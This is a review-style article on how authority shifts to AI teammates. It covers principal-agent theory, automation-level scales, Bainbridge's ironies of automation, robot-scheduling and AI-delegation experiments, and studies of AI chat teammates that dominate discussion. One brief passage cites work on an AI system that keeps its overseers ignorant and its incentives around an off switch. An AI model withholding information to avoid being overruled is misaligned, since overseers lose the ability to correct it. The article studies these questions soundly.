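# Delegating authority to AI teammates: human control, leadership and accountability

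## Authority, responsibility and control when a machine joins a team

An AI teammate is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that proposes, decides or acts alongside people working on a shared task. It may recommend which patient a ward should see next, or write most of a team's software. An organisation that brings in such a system must decide how much to delegate to it. Delegation means giving another party the right to act or decide on one's behalf. The case for delegating more is clear when the system knows more or works faster than the people around it, but the effect on those people is less clear.

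Under the heading "More responsibility – loss of control", *Machines as teammates* (Seeber, Bittner and colleagues, 2019) suggests that employers might consider giving machines more authority if the machines have better answers than humans. People who take a lesser role might then fear a takeover and feel inferior. They might keep only nominal control, which is formal authority without any practical effect on the decision. They might also feel that power and leadership were shifting informally, with no change in anyone's official role.

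The prediction came from a survey that the researchers ran between 28 February and 19 March 2018. The respondents were 65 specialists in collaboration: 42 invited experts, 15 authors from the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, and 8 of the researchers' own co-authors. They read a short story about a hurricane in Florida, in which an AI weather expert called Kate disagrees with a technician about where to send a repair robot. They then wrote down 819 research questions that the field would have to answer before such teams could exist. A group of 12 sorted these into themes and into 17 pairs of a benefit and a danger, including the pair quoted above.

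The survey gathered expectations, not evidence about actual teams. Seeber and colleagues describe the contributions as "qualified opinions", explain that they often combined several people's remarks into one pair, and say they do not mean to suggest that one half of a pair causes the other.

The prediction contains four claims, and each can be true without the rest:

- Organisations give more authority to machines that perform better.
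- The people in charge keep only nominal control.
- People feel inferior to the machine or afraid of it.
- Leadership passes informally, without anyone having decided that it should.

Seeber and colleagues print most of the contributions in an appendix, which shows that each claim rests on only one or two remarks. One respondent asked whether a machine with better answers should get more authority, which is a question about what is right rather than a forecast. The remark cited for feelings of inferiority is about office politics. Another respondent came closer to that claim, writing that people may sometimes feel machines are superior because they forget nothing and process information quickly and accurately. The claims about nominal control and the informal transfer of leadership both come from one respondent, who compared people overseeing fast machines to people sitting in autonomous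 vehicles.

That person's remark about leadership is also more specific than the published prediction, because it ties the transfer of leadership to differences in how well people work with machines. On that reading, the new leader could be the colleague who handles the machine best. The respondent went on to ask for new roles in "machine coordination" that would make such leadership visible. A machine that sets a team's direction without being assigned that role is a different case and requires separate evidence.

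### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Economists and sociologists define authority through rights. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) starts from Herbert Simon's definition of authority as the right to select actions that affect part or the whole of an organisation. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), an organisation's rules can attach decision rights, and an expectation of compliance, to a machine's output without the machine holding authority as a person in a post does. Whether people regard this arrangement as appropriate is a separate question of legitimacy.

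A party is responsible for an outcome when the outcome is rightly attributed to that party. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to others and bear the consequences. Suppose a bank refuses every loan that a scoring system marks as risky unless a loan officer objects, and an officer lets a mistaken refusal through. The bank's rule gives the scoring system authority to refuse loans unless an officer objects. The officer is accountable because she has to explain the refusal to the customer and to her superiors. Responsibility might lie with the officer for acting hastily, with the developer for using faulty data, or with the bank for its choice of threshold, and finding out requires examining the case.

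Authority can therefore move to a machine while accountability stays with people. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) general agreement that AI systems are not moral agents and cannot be held morally accountable for what they do. The person who has to answer instead may become what scholars call a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

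### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

Their model has a manager and a subordinate. (Economists call them the "principal" and the "agent", which here does not mean an AI agent.) There are several possible projects, and at first they all look alike. Each would bring the manager some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as a better career or less work. For both of them, at least one project is so bad that doing nothing is better than picking blindly. Both can investigate the projects, which takes effort. With probability E, the manager learns what every project is worth, and otherwise learns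 nothing. The subordinate succeeds with probability e. The manager keeps the right to choose the project.

With probability E, the superior knows the projects and chooses her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. With probability (1 − E)e, only the subordinate knows them, so he proposes his favourite and she accepts. Otherwise, neither knows them and no project goes ahead. The probability that the subordinate's proposal determines which project goes ahead, (1 − E)e, therefore measures his real authority.

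In an invented example, a machine takes the subordinate's place. It always has an informed proposal, so e = 1, and 1,000 decisions come up in a year. A manager who is informed in eight cases out of ten (E = 0.8) leaves 200 decisions to the machine. If she is later informed in only one case out of ten (E = 0.1), she leaves it 900. She still has the formal right to overrule any of the 1,000.

In the model, her acceptance is rational and doesn't depend on laziness or awe. If she chose a project herself, she might pick a terrible one, and if she refused them all, she would get nothing. Aghion and Tirole assume that her interests and the subordinate's overlap to some degree, so his favourite project brings her a profit on average. They write the overlap as α, a number above 0 and at most 1. If her own favourite would yield her a profit of B, his yields her αB on average.

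A footnote in the paper makes clear that the result depends on these assumptions. Suppose one of the serious projects would lose the manager money, and the subordinate can prove which one it is. Even an uninformed manager can then withhold her approval until the subordinate has ruled that project out. A veto is therefore useful to someone who cannot judge the whole proposal, if she can demand and check proof about part of it.

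Losing real authority also harms the manager less when α is high, because the subordinate then wants nearly the same things she does. In the example, with α = 0.9 and leaving effort aside, her average benefit per decision falls from 0.98B to 0.91B when E drops from 0.8 to 0.1. With α = 0.5, the same drop in E reduces it from 0.90B to 0.55B.

The model also gives a reason to expect that a better machine would cause the shift by itself. The manager's gain from a little more investigation is proportional to (1 − αe)B, the difference between the value of her preferred option and what she would otherwise expect to get. With α = 0.9, the factor (1 − αe) is 0.55 if the subordinate is informed half the time and 0.1 if he is always informed. She therefore investigates less as e rises, and E falls. Overload and urgency also lower E, because a manager with many subordinates has less attention for each,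 and one who faces a short deadline checks briefly or not at all.

An outsider would find this hard to see. Aghion and Tirole suggest, among other measures, counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates and correcting for proposals that subordinates withhold because they expect a refusal. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that both parties favour the same project. With α = 0.9, the manager in the example overrules the machine 80 times in 1,000 when E = 0.8, and 10 times when E = 0.1. The acceptance rate rises only from 92 to 99 per cent, while the number of decisions that the machine settles rises from 200 to 900.

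It is uncertain how well these theories apply to machines. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that they largely predate modern AI and do not consider an AI model as one of the decision-makers. One of Aghion and Tirole's main arguments for handing over formal authority as well is that a subordinate tries harder once nobody can overrule him, but it is not clear that a machine's effort depends on this. In their model, the manager also always knows whether she is informed, whereas a real manager may wrongly believe that she has understood a recommendation.

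Aghion and Tirole show that when a subordinate's interests overlap little with his superior's, he gains by keeping the superior ignorant, since an informed superior would overrule him. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this idea to an AI system that acts strategically. The system's beliefs about what the human knows would matter, as would its incentive to share the information a person needs to use an off switch well.

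### Scales of automation and of user roles

Engineers have long graded how much they delegate to machines. The practice began in 1978 with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote work under the sea, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI systems by risk. Parasuraman and colleagues later extended the scale to four kinds of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can thus do nearly all of the analysis while a person still makes the choice. The original scale is still used as a reference, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) maps its own five levels onto it.

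AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps without a new instruction for each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a more recent scale for these agents, based on five roles that a user can have.

| The user's role | What the AI agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request and may suggest steps | Plans and directs the work |
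| Collaborator | Plans and works on its own share | Edits the plan, divides the work, takes over at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and leads over long stretches | Gives feedback and preferences, can pause the agent |
| Approver | Works alone until it needs help or permission | Removes the obstacle or gives the permission |
| Observer | Plans, decides and executes everything | Watches |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with an imaginary AI agent that is asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The request, the model and the tools stay the same at every level. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms while the user reads. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans the whole study and asks for comments, and the user may have no means of taking direct control. The paper argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate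 from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. So if the claim that better machines receive more authority comes true, it will be because somebody chose to give them that authority.

The approver's role can take quite different forms. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the user needs to step in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, so the agent's own assessment determines when a person gets to decide. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, the agent needs approval in specified risk scenarios, so whoever specifies them determines when a person gets to decide.

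Such scales record formal authority. Managers with E = 0.8 and E = 0.1 are both approvers, although one controls most of the outcomes and the other very few. A manager can go from controlling most outcomes to controlling very few in an afternoon because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone must approve many requests in a row.

### The skill needed to take over

In the model, the manager can become informed again whenever she makes the effort. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to doubt that real people can. The paper discusses process plants, with examples from the flight deck, and focuses on the overseer, whose job is to watch an automatic system and stop or correct it.

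Designers, she argued, automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing to either side of the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves also suffers, because people retrieve well only what they use often and learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result. Yet a takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs to be more skilled than average.

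The operator also does not know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so. Researchers now describe this lack of knowledge as a loss of situation awareness, meaning that the person no longer knows what state the system is in or where it is heading.

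People may be unable to monitor a machine effectively. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated observers could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Her deeper objection applies even to an attentive overseer. Organisations often install a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the job. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for the overseer to then use that same judgement to decide which of the computer's decisions are acceptable.

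Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies and reports no measurements of its own. The half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, so it may not apply to someone reviewing a steady flow of varied proposals. Still, her argument about skill changes what we should expect from the model. If people stay informed by making decisions, then each year in which the machine settles 900 cases makes it harder for the manager to be informed the next year, and E would keep falling even if the machine stopped improving. Bainbridge suspected something similar in the plants of her day, where former manual operators were monitoring the automatic systems with skills that their successors would never acquire. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

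Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, for their standing among colleagues and their confidence that they could take over if they had to. This is only one anecdote, but the operators in it wanted more than nominal control and acted to get it.

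### Deference and informal authority

A person may also defer to a machine in cases she understands. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The manager in the model never does this, because she acts on what she knows whenever she is informed. If she instead accepted the machine's proposal in a quarter of the 800 cases she understood, the machine would settle 400 decisions a year rather than 200. More information would help in the cases she does not understand, but it would do little in these additional cases, because she already has the information and sets it aside.

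Seeber and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert polygraph examiners worked with an AI system to detect deception but did not become more accurate. The system's challenges threatened the examiners' confidence in their own ability, and they disregarded correct recommendations. In another study they mention, children adopted the opinion of robots instead of using their own judgement. Its title, "Children conform, adults resist", indicates that adults did not.

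Earp and colleagues distinguish authority from power and knowledge, and ask whether a machine can have it. If authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, then an AI system that gives orders is like a small child commanding her older siblings, who may play along but have no obligation to obey. They leave open whether machines can have authority, but argue that people may come to act as if they did. When a system keeps showing high competence in some field, its users may gradually come to defer to it by default, creating an informal hierarchy that does not appear on any organisation chart.

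One example is an AI teacher that explains well, notices confusion and sets useful assignments. When it tells the class to stop talking and hand in the homework, the pupils may feel they ought to obey, and not only because a human head teacher backs it.

Earp and colleagues argue that this is likely, but they did not test it. They also acknowledge the opposite possibility, that most people may refuse to give up important decisions entirely, however capable the machine, because it seems too risky or because they think technology ought to serve. Their mechanism also differs from Aghion and Tirole's, in which real authority comes from information that the subordinate actually has. Informal authority comes from what people believe about the machine's competence, so a system could gain it by seeming better than it is, or fail to gain any despite really being better.

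## Experiments in which a robot or AI assigns the work

Experimenters can give a machine the right to allocate a team's work and then observe how people respond. This leadership is assigned, whereas the informal transfer predicted in 2018 would be emergent, meaning that nobody would appoint the machine. Experiments on work allocation therefore provide more evidence about the predictions of fear and lost control than about that transfer.

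### A robot that schedules an assembly team

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that bears on the prediction, although it came three years before the survey. Each participant assembled parts of a Lego model with a PR2, a wheeled robot that acted as "co-leader", and an experimenter who acted as an assistant. The assistant worked at a nearly constant speed and did not help with the planning.

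The model came in eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch each kit from an inspection station, after checking its contents, and then build it. People could do both jobs, but the robot could only fetch, and it took two minutes per kit, longer than an average person. Only one worker at a time could use each of the two inspection stations, and the team had to finish building a kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it, so a poor plan could leave people idle.

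A plan had to settle who did which job (allocation) and in what order (sequencing). A scheduling program called Tercio always did the sequencing and signalled to everyone when to start each job. The three arrangements differed only in who had the right to allocate. The 24 participants, average age 27, came from around a university campus. Each worked under all three, and the experimenters balanced the order so that practice would not favour any one.

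| Who allocated the jobs | Average planning time | Average assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| The participant allocated everything | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The participant chose his or her own jobs, and the robot allocated the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot allocated everything | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

Letting the robot allocate everything cut the total time from 897 to 550 seconds. Faster planning accounted for 285 of the 347 seconds saved. That saving might shrink with practice, since each participant drew up a full plan only once. The other 62 seconds, about 11 per cent of the assembly time, came from a better plan.

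In the experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it allocated all the work, and least willing when they had to allocate it all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like partial control best. Participants also answered 21 questions about the robot and the team after each round, and they did not favour shared control over full robot control on any of them. The paper reports significance levels for the ratings (p < 0.001 for the main comparison) rather than averages, so it shows that people preferred the robot's control but not how strongly.

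Some participants disagreed. One wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". In their first report on the same 24 people, in 2014, Gombolay and colleagues also quoted a participant who thought that people might resent a robot telling them what to do, and that their lost motivation could cancel out any time saved. This was a prediction about workers in general, much like those in the 2018 survey, rather than a description of how the participant had felt. Others suggested that the robot should assign the jobs but let a person who was overwhelmed or bored override it.

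### Why people gave up authority willingly

Authority was also a chore in the Lego experiment, although the 2018 prediction is based on the assumption that people want to keep it. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache" and thought the robot did a much better job. Another liked that the team leader's ego could no longer influence the schedule.

Aghion and Tirole's model helps to explain why these people lost so little by ceding authority. The experimenters had told them to minimise the time spent on planning and assembly, and the robot's program searched for an efficient schedule. The participants' goals and the robot's objective therefore overlapped almost completely (α was close to 1), and a participant who gave up the decision could expect nearly the result she wanted without having to plan. The overlap was smaller for a participant who wanted to pick the more enjoyable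 jobs, even if the work took slightly longer, and who preferred to share control.

Two of the 21 questions come close to the feelings in the prediction: whether participants felt uncomfortable with the robot, and whether they had been necessary to the team's success. Neither answer differed significantly between the three arrangements. With only 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

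Gombolay and colleagues conclude that people may care more about being part of an efficient team than about having a say in the schedule. The experiment cannot fully support this, because giving the robot control both made the team faster and spared people the planning. No participant worked with a robot that planned badly, which would have separated these two effects.

People's impressions of efficiency are also unreliable. The participants never learned their times, so they based their ratings on how fast the work felt. In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) later had 18 people work under four schedules of about the same length. The robot gave them either jobs they liked or jobs they disliked, and either a normal load or about half of one. People rated the robot and the team more highly when they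 got the jobs they liked, and also when they had more to do. When they had both, they felt more strongly that the team had finished in the least time possible, although it had been no faster. Some of people's apparent preference for efficiency may therefore be a preference for being busy with work they like.

### A human co-leader for comparison

To test whether people simply like having somebody else do the planning, Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second group of the same size and replaced the robot with a human co-leader. The co-leader pretended to draw up the schedule with pen and paper while an experimenter ran Tercio out of sight. The co-leader also fetched kits at the robot's slow pace, which the experimenters explained as an extra check of the parts. Both groups therefore followed schedules from the same program, and the only difference was who appeared to have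 made them.

Participants felt that the human co-leader liked and appreciated them more than the robot did, and they reported more mutual trust and respect with the human. But the co-leader's level of authority affected their ratings less when the co-leader was human. Ratings differed between the three arrangements on nine of the 21 questions with the robot and on two with the human, which concerned satisfaction with the team's performance and whether the team had finished in the least time possible.

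Gombolay and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people expect a human colleague to be able to plan but are not used to a robot that can. The human's ratings may also have had less room to rise because they started higher. The statistical test for the difference compares each person in one group with each person in the other. This turns 48 people into 576 pairs, so the very small p-values overstate how certain the difference is.

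The two groups also differed when they chose their own jobs. Those working with the robot co-leader took on about 12 per cent more work than it gave them when it had full control, while those working with the human co-leader took on about 11 per cent less. The researchers suggest that people underestimate how long their own work takes and overestimate how long others need, and that this error may be greater with a robot. In their 2014 report, 58 per cent of participants chose more self-contained work under shared control than the robot would have assigned them, compared with 38 per cent when they allocated everything. People with authority over only part of a plan may use it to avoid depending on others. Both patterns came from searching the data afterwards, so they are tentative and need testing.

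Based on these findings, Gombolay and colleagues advised roboticists to give robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, but their next study gave a reason for caution.

### What people stop noticing

The 2017 paper also reports an experiment on situation awareness. It used the same Lego task and the same three ways of allocating jobs, but each of the 20 participants worked under only one of them. Each participant had three minutes to study the finished plan. About 200 seconds into the work, the experimenter stopped the team without warning and asked the participant what each member was doing, had done and would do next. The researchers counted every job that the participant named wrongly or left out.

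When the robot assigned all the jobs, people made an average of 2.13 mistakes about what the team was doing at that moment, compared with 0.67 when they chose their own jobs and 1.00 when they assigned all the jobs themselves. The 1.00 average did not differ significantly from the other two. The gap was wider when people listed everything the team had done so far, with 7.88 mistakes under the robot's plan and 3.38 under the participant's own. These averages are rough because each group had about seven people.

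Everyone had the same three minutes to study the plan, so the difference probably comes from having made it. This fits Bainbridge's argument about learning by acting, but the skills she described faded much more slowly, whereas here people knew less about their team within four minutes of the start. They were aware of this, since those who had allocated everything were also more confident that they knew what was going on.

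People therefore knew least about their own team under the arrangement that participants in the earlier experiment liked best. Gombolay and colleagues recommend that a person keep the main authority if she will probably have to step in, or if a badly informed intervention would have serious consequences. Otherwise, they think the robot can safely keep it. The rule is sensible, but the experiment does not show how well people would have taken over. The nearest thing to a takeover was a question about who would do the remaining jobs if the robot dropped out, and the paper reports no scores for it.

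### An AI that decides which cases people get

A machine can also allocate work case by case, keeping some cases and passing on the rest. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, studied this with 449 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The study used 100 photographs, each with ten possible labels, one of them correct.

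An image-recognition system labelled 77 per cent of the photographs correctly on its own, and people working alone averaged about 72 per cent. Another 154 people could pass any photograph to the AI, and they reached 74 per cent, a gain over working alone that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). When the AI decided which photographs to pass to a person, the pair reached 87 per cent. The two ways of delegating differed by 1.56 standard deviations, which is very large for a behavioural experiment.

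For each photograph, the AI gave its best label a score that served as an estimate of the chance that the label was right. If the score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the AI passed the photograph to the person, and otherwise kept it. This rule depends on realistic scores, and the AI's scores were realistic on average. The mean score was 0.769, and the AI got 77 of the 100 photographs right. The rule worked even with people who were poor at the task, and only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone.

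People delegated badly because they could not tell which photographs they would get wrong. They rightly delegated fewer of the easy ones. But among photographs that fewer than 70 per cent of people labelled correctly, they delegated about 18 per cent, regardless of difficulty.

In a second study, with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues explained that a good rule is to delegate unless you are certain. People did delegate much more, but accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points, which could again be chance. Automatic enforcement of the rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points, but only to about the level of the AI alone. Reluctance to rely on a machine therefore cannot be the main problem.

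This matters for anyone who keeps the formal right to decide. Unlike the manager in Aghion and Tirole's model, the people in these studies often did not know whether they were informed. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI, describes research in which showing users where an AI tends to fail improved the team's performance. If people also misjudge where they themselves will fail, this helps with only part of the problem.

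Nobody in the first study received work from the AI. The 146 people in the last group labelled all 100 photographs, and the researchers worked out afterwards which answers the AI would have used. The 87 per cent therefore measures accuracy, not how people feel or how well they concentrate when a machine sends them only the cases that are hard for it.

According to the same review, Hemmer and colleagues also found that delegation by an AI improved people's performance and their satisfaction with the task, whether or not they knew that the AI was delegating. Those who did not know cannot have been reacting to the machine's authority, so their satisfaction must have come from the work itself, perhaps because the cases suited them or because they did well. People's satisfaction when a machine assigns their work may therefore be unrelated to whether they accept it as a leader.

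### Customers of a team that a robot leads

People outside a team may object to an arrangement that its members accept. The Academy of Marketing Science's *Why Who Leads a Human–Robot Team Matters* summarises studies by Shanks, Scott and colleagues, published in 2024, on how healthcare customers respond to teams of people and robots. Customers felt less comfortable and more anxious when the robot led the team than when it assisted a human. The anxiety reduced their trust, their satisfaction and their willingness to return or recommend the service.

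Shanks and colleagues attribute this to legitimacy rather than a dislike of technology. Customers saw a robot in charge as having less rightful authority than a human, and as a less powerful and capable leader. The reaction was weaker among customers more comfortable with hierarchy. It also weakened when customers could choose their robot, or when the provider stressed what the robot does better than a person. The summary does not report the size of these effects. The researchers still advise healthcare organisations always to make the nurse or doctor the clear leader.

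The studies differ in more than whether participants were inside or outside the team, so they don't establish that outsiders mind robot leadership and insiders do not. A patient has her health at stake and doesn't benefit from the convenience of a ready-made schedule, whereas the Lego builders had little to lose and were spared the trouble of making one. A nurse who took orders from a robot might react more like the patient than like the builders. The comparison does show that team members' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the people they serve will accept the team's leader.

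### Short sessions with little at stake

Gombolay and colleagues point out that their participants were students and young professionals whose livelihoods robots did not threaten. Each spent one 90-minute session with the robot, while a factory worker might spend years with one. The participants also had no position in the team to defend, unlike the operators in Bainbridge's anecdote who switched their plant to manual control at night.

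Despite these limits, the result that a scheduling program plans faster and better than a beginner probably carries over to other work with fixed jobs, known durations and an agreed goal. Participants' willingness to cede authority is less likely to carry over, because it depended on overlapping interests that the experimenters had created. In a workplace, a schedule also determines who gets the tiring jobs and who learns a new skill, so workers and their employer may want different plans.

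If people worked with the robot for longer, they might grow bored with jobs they never chose, or become so used to its plans that making their own seemed absurd. The loss of awareness could become more serious over time if people also stopped practising how to plan, but nobody in these experiments worked with the robot long enough for that to happen.

### Leadership that nobody assigns

In the Lego experiments, the researchers decided who would allocate the work, so the results cannot show whether a machine would have acquired that role by itself. Participants who welcomed the robot's plan were accepting an arrangement that the researchers had set up. Colleagues may not even regard whoever allocates the work as a leader. In the group with a human co-leader, participants did not rate the person who did the scheduling as significantly more important than the person who did the most work.

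People who work in teams with language models have more opportunity to hand over authority informally. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) examines teams in which the AI can edit text, choose images and send messages to its human partner. It argues that delegating to another person involves negotiation and trust, whereas delegating to an AI is socially easier because there is no relationship or social standing to protect. This suggests that an informal transfer of authority might begin with a team member handing over one small piece of work after another, without anyone asking who is in charge. Still, someone who asks an AI to rewrite a paragraph has delegated a task and may keep full control of the project's direction.

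*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents in everyday life and work, measures how much leadership people would like an AI to have when they do an activity together. The answers show what people prefer when they imagine choosing the arrangement. The 2018 prediction is about a shift that happens without a choice, so it could still come true even if a large majority opposed AI leadership.

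A direct test would need a team with no appointed leader and a language-model teammate that can make proposals. Researchers would record whose proposals set the team's direction and compare this with teams in which a person made the same proposals. They would also have to include some bad proposals. If the team adopted only the AI's good proposals, the AI would have real authority based on its knowledge. If the team also followed the bad ones, even when its members knew enough to reject them, that would be evidence for the habitual deference that Earp and colleagues describe.

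## How people react to a capable or influential AI teammate

The 2018 prediction combines a feeling of inferiority with a fear of takeover, but people can have one without the other. People who work with a capable machine may lose confidence in their own skill, fear for their jobs, or talk less with the rest of the team. They may also resist the machine by ignoring its advice or trying harder to control events themselves.

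These reactions have different consequences for who decides. Someone who has lost confidence might accept whatever the machine proposes, which would give it the informal authority that Earp and colleagues describe. An expert who feels threatened might reject everything it proposes, so a better machine could end up with less influence. Fear of replacement may not affect whether people accept the machine's proposals, since an employee can follow all of them and still worry about losing their job.

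*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of teams of people and AI from 2015 to 2025. Performance was the most common subject, followed by trust, explainability, decision-making and team processes. People's opinion of their own ability was not among the leading subjects, and the evidence on it comes from scattered studies with different tasks and measures.

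### Experts whom a machine contradicts

The experiment on polygraph examiners that Seeber and colleagues cite appears to be the one in *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?* (Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues, 2013). Aaron Elkins co-wrote both papers. The participants were 178 professionals who assess whether people are telling the truth, 134 from the American Polygraph Association and 44 from Frontex, the European Union's border agency. They worked with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, which contradicted their judgements about deception immediately after they made them.

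Elkins and colleagues suspected that experts ignore such systems because being contradicted threatens their view of themselves. Earlier research had found that affirming people in an unrelated area of life makes them less defensive about information that conflicts with their opinions. If experts dismiss a machine's advice because they feel threatened, affirming them beforehand should make them treat the advice more fairly. Affirmation made the experts more objective towards the system but did not make their judgements more accurate. The researchers concluded that experts feel threatened when an advanced system contradicts them.

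Seeber and colleagues write that the examiners disregarded correct recommendations, but Elkins and colleagues say only that the recommendations contradicted the examiners, and those recommendations may have been wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a system that always contradicts the expert is right only when the expert is wrong. If experts would be right 60 per cent of the time on their own, they would be right only 40 per cent of the time if they always deferred to such a system. This could explain why greater objectivity did not improve accuracy. The experiment supports the claim that threat makes experts dismissive, but it is weak evidence that pride made them reject correct answers.

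It is also unclear whether the examiners ever felt inferior. A threat to someone's confidence may leave it intact, and the examiners may have protected theirs by dismissing the advice. Either way, the experiment points towards experts resisting advice rather than deferring to it so readily that their control becomes a formality.

### A teammate whose influence grows or shrinks

People cannot easily ignore an AI teammate that controls something the whole team needs. In *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*, Flathmann and colleagues varied how much influence an AI teammate had over a team's shared resources. Its influence increased over time in some teams and decreased in others. The researchers measured people's performance and collected participants' accounts of the experience.

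People's performance could stop improving when the AI's influence grew, and they could be encouraged to do better when it shrank. They may have stopped improving because they got less practice as the machine's share grew, as Bainbridge would expect, or because they tried less hard when the machine was already handling the resources. They might also have given up because they felt outclassed. The halt in improvement alone doesn't show which of these caused it.

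People also reported a greater mental workload when the AI was highly influential, which suggests they were not simply making less effort. Keeping track of a powerful teammate may itself take effort, especially if its actions keep changing what a person can do next.

The AI's influence did not consistently affect whether people accepted it. Flathmann and colleagues found that people accepted an AI teammate if it used its influence over the resources to benefit their personal goals. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, acceptance depended more on α, the overlap of interests, than on how much the machine controlled. This fits the Lego experiment, where participants willingly gave up the right to allocate work. It also suggests that acceptance is a poor warning signal, because a team could be content with its AI teammate even though its human members had stopped improving.

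Organisations usually give a machine more authority as it proves capable. These results are a reason to consider the reverse for people who are still learning, with the machine doing much of the work at first and less later.

### Less conversation between people

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), Nixon, Choi and colleagues tested whether people withdraw from discussion when they have an AI teammate. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026), by the consultant Scott Graffius, describes the study's design and results. The experiment randomised about 80 undergraduates into 16 teams of two students and an AI, and 17 teams of three students. Each team had 18 minutes of text chat to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue, and nobody was in charge. The AI, Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model, played a team member called "Clever Lamarr".

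The AI talked more than anyone else, but its messages contained the least new information. Its settings capped each message at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it must have dominated by posting often. Students in the mixed teams were less responsive to one another than those in the all-human teams, from early in the session. They also reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status, and they felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

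The researchers measured responsiveness by applying Group Communication Analysis to the chat, and used questionnaires to measure belonging, status and feeling valued. Lower status is close to the inferiority predicted in 2018, but this AI was hardly superior, since it contributed little new information. Students who felt less important beside it were probably reacting to its constant talking, as they might to a talkative person. If so, a team could avoid the problem by making its AI quieter, without making it less capable.

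Graffius raises several objections. The mixed teams had one human fewer, so each student had only one fellow student to respond to. The researchers used per-student measures to reduce this problem, but smaller groups still talk differently. The researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so the link between its dominance and feeling undervalued is only a correlation. Students who already felt left out may have written less, leaving the AI with a larger share of the conversation. The mixed teams included only three men, and the study had no strong measure of how well the teams decided. Graffius expects that a differently configured AI would avoid the negative social effects, though he accepts that this too needs testing.

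Other studies suggest that the pattern is not limited to this one AI. *Coordinating Minds*, a conference poster, describes a randomised trial in which undergraduates solved a structured problem in an online chat, with or without an AI collaborator. The all-human teams reported learning more from one another and considering everyone's ideas more inclusively. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) analysed conversations between students and autonomous GPT-4 agents, and found that the agents often dominated the group's decisions while remaining socially detached.

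That last finding is about leadership as well as withdrawal, because an AI that drives a group's decisions has real authority even if nobody appointed it. But an analysis of who steered the conversation cannot show whether the students had good reason to follow the AI. They may have lacked better ideas, or they may have given in to the AI's persistence.

People can react to an AI teammate without knowing that it is an AI. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes groups of three in which one or two members could be AI agents, either supportive or contrarian. Everyone appeared in the chat as Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and participants had to guess at the end who was human. According to the paper, AI personas that people failed to detect still changed how the groups worked. Someone who believes that Stuart is a person may dislike him or speak less around him, but not because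 they feel inferior to a machine.

An AI can also affect a conversation through its vocabulary. Riedl et al. (2024) explain that groups using the same names for things find it easier to keep a common focus and come to see the task in a similar way. In their two randomised experiments, exposure to an AI changed the language that people used with each other. This influence is modest, but a team that adopts an AI's terms may also adopt its way of dividing up the problem, without anyone thinking of this as handing over authority.

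### More steering beside a supposed AI

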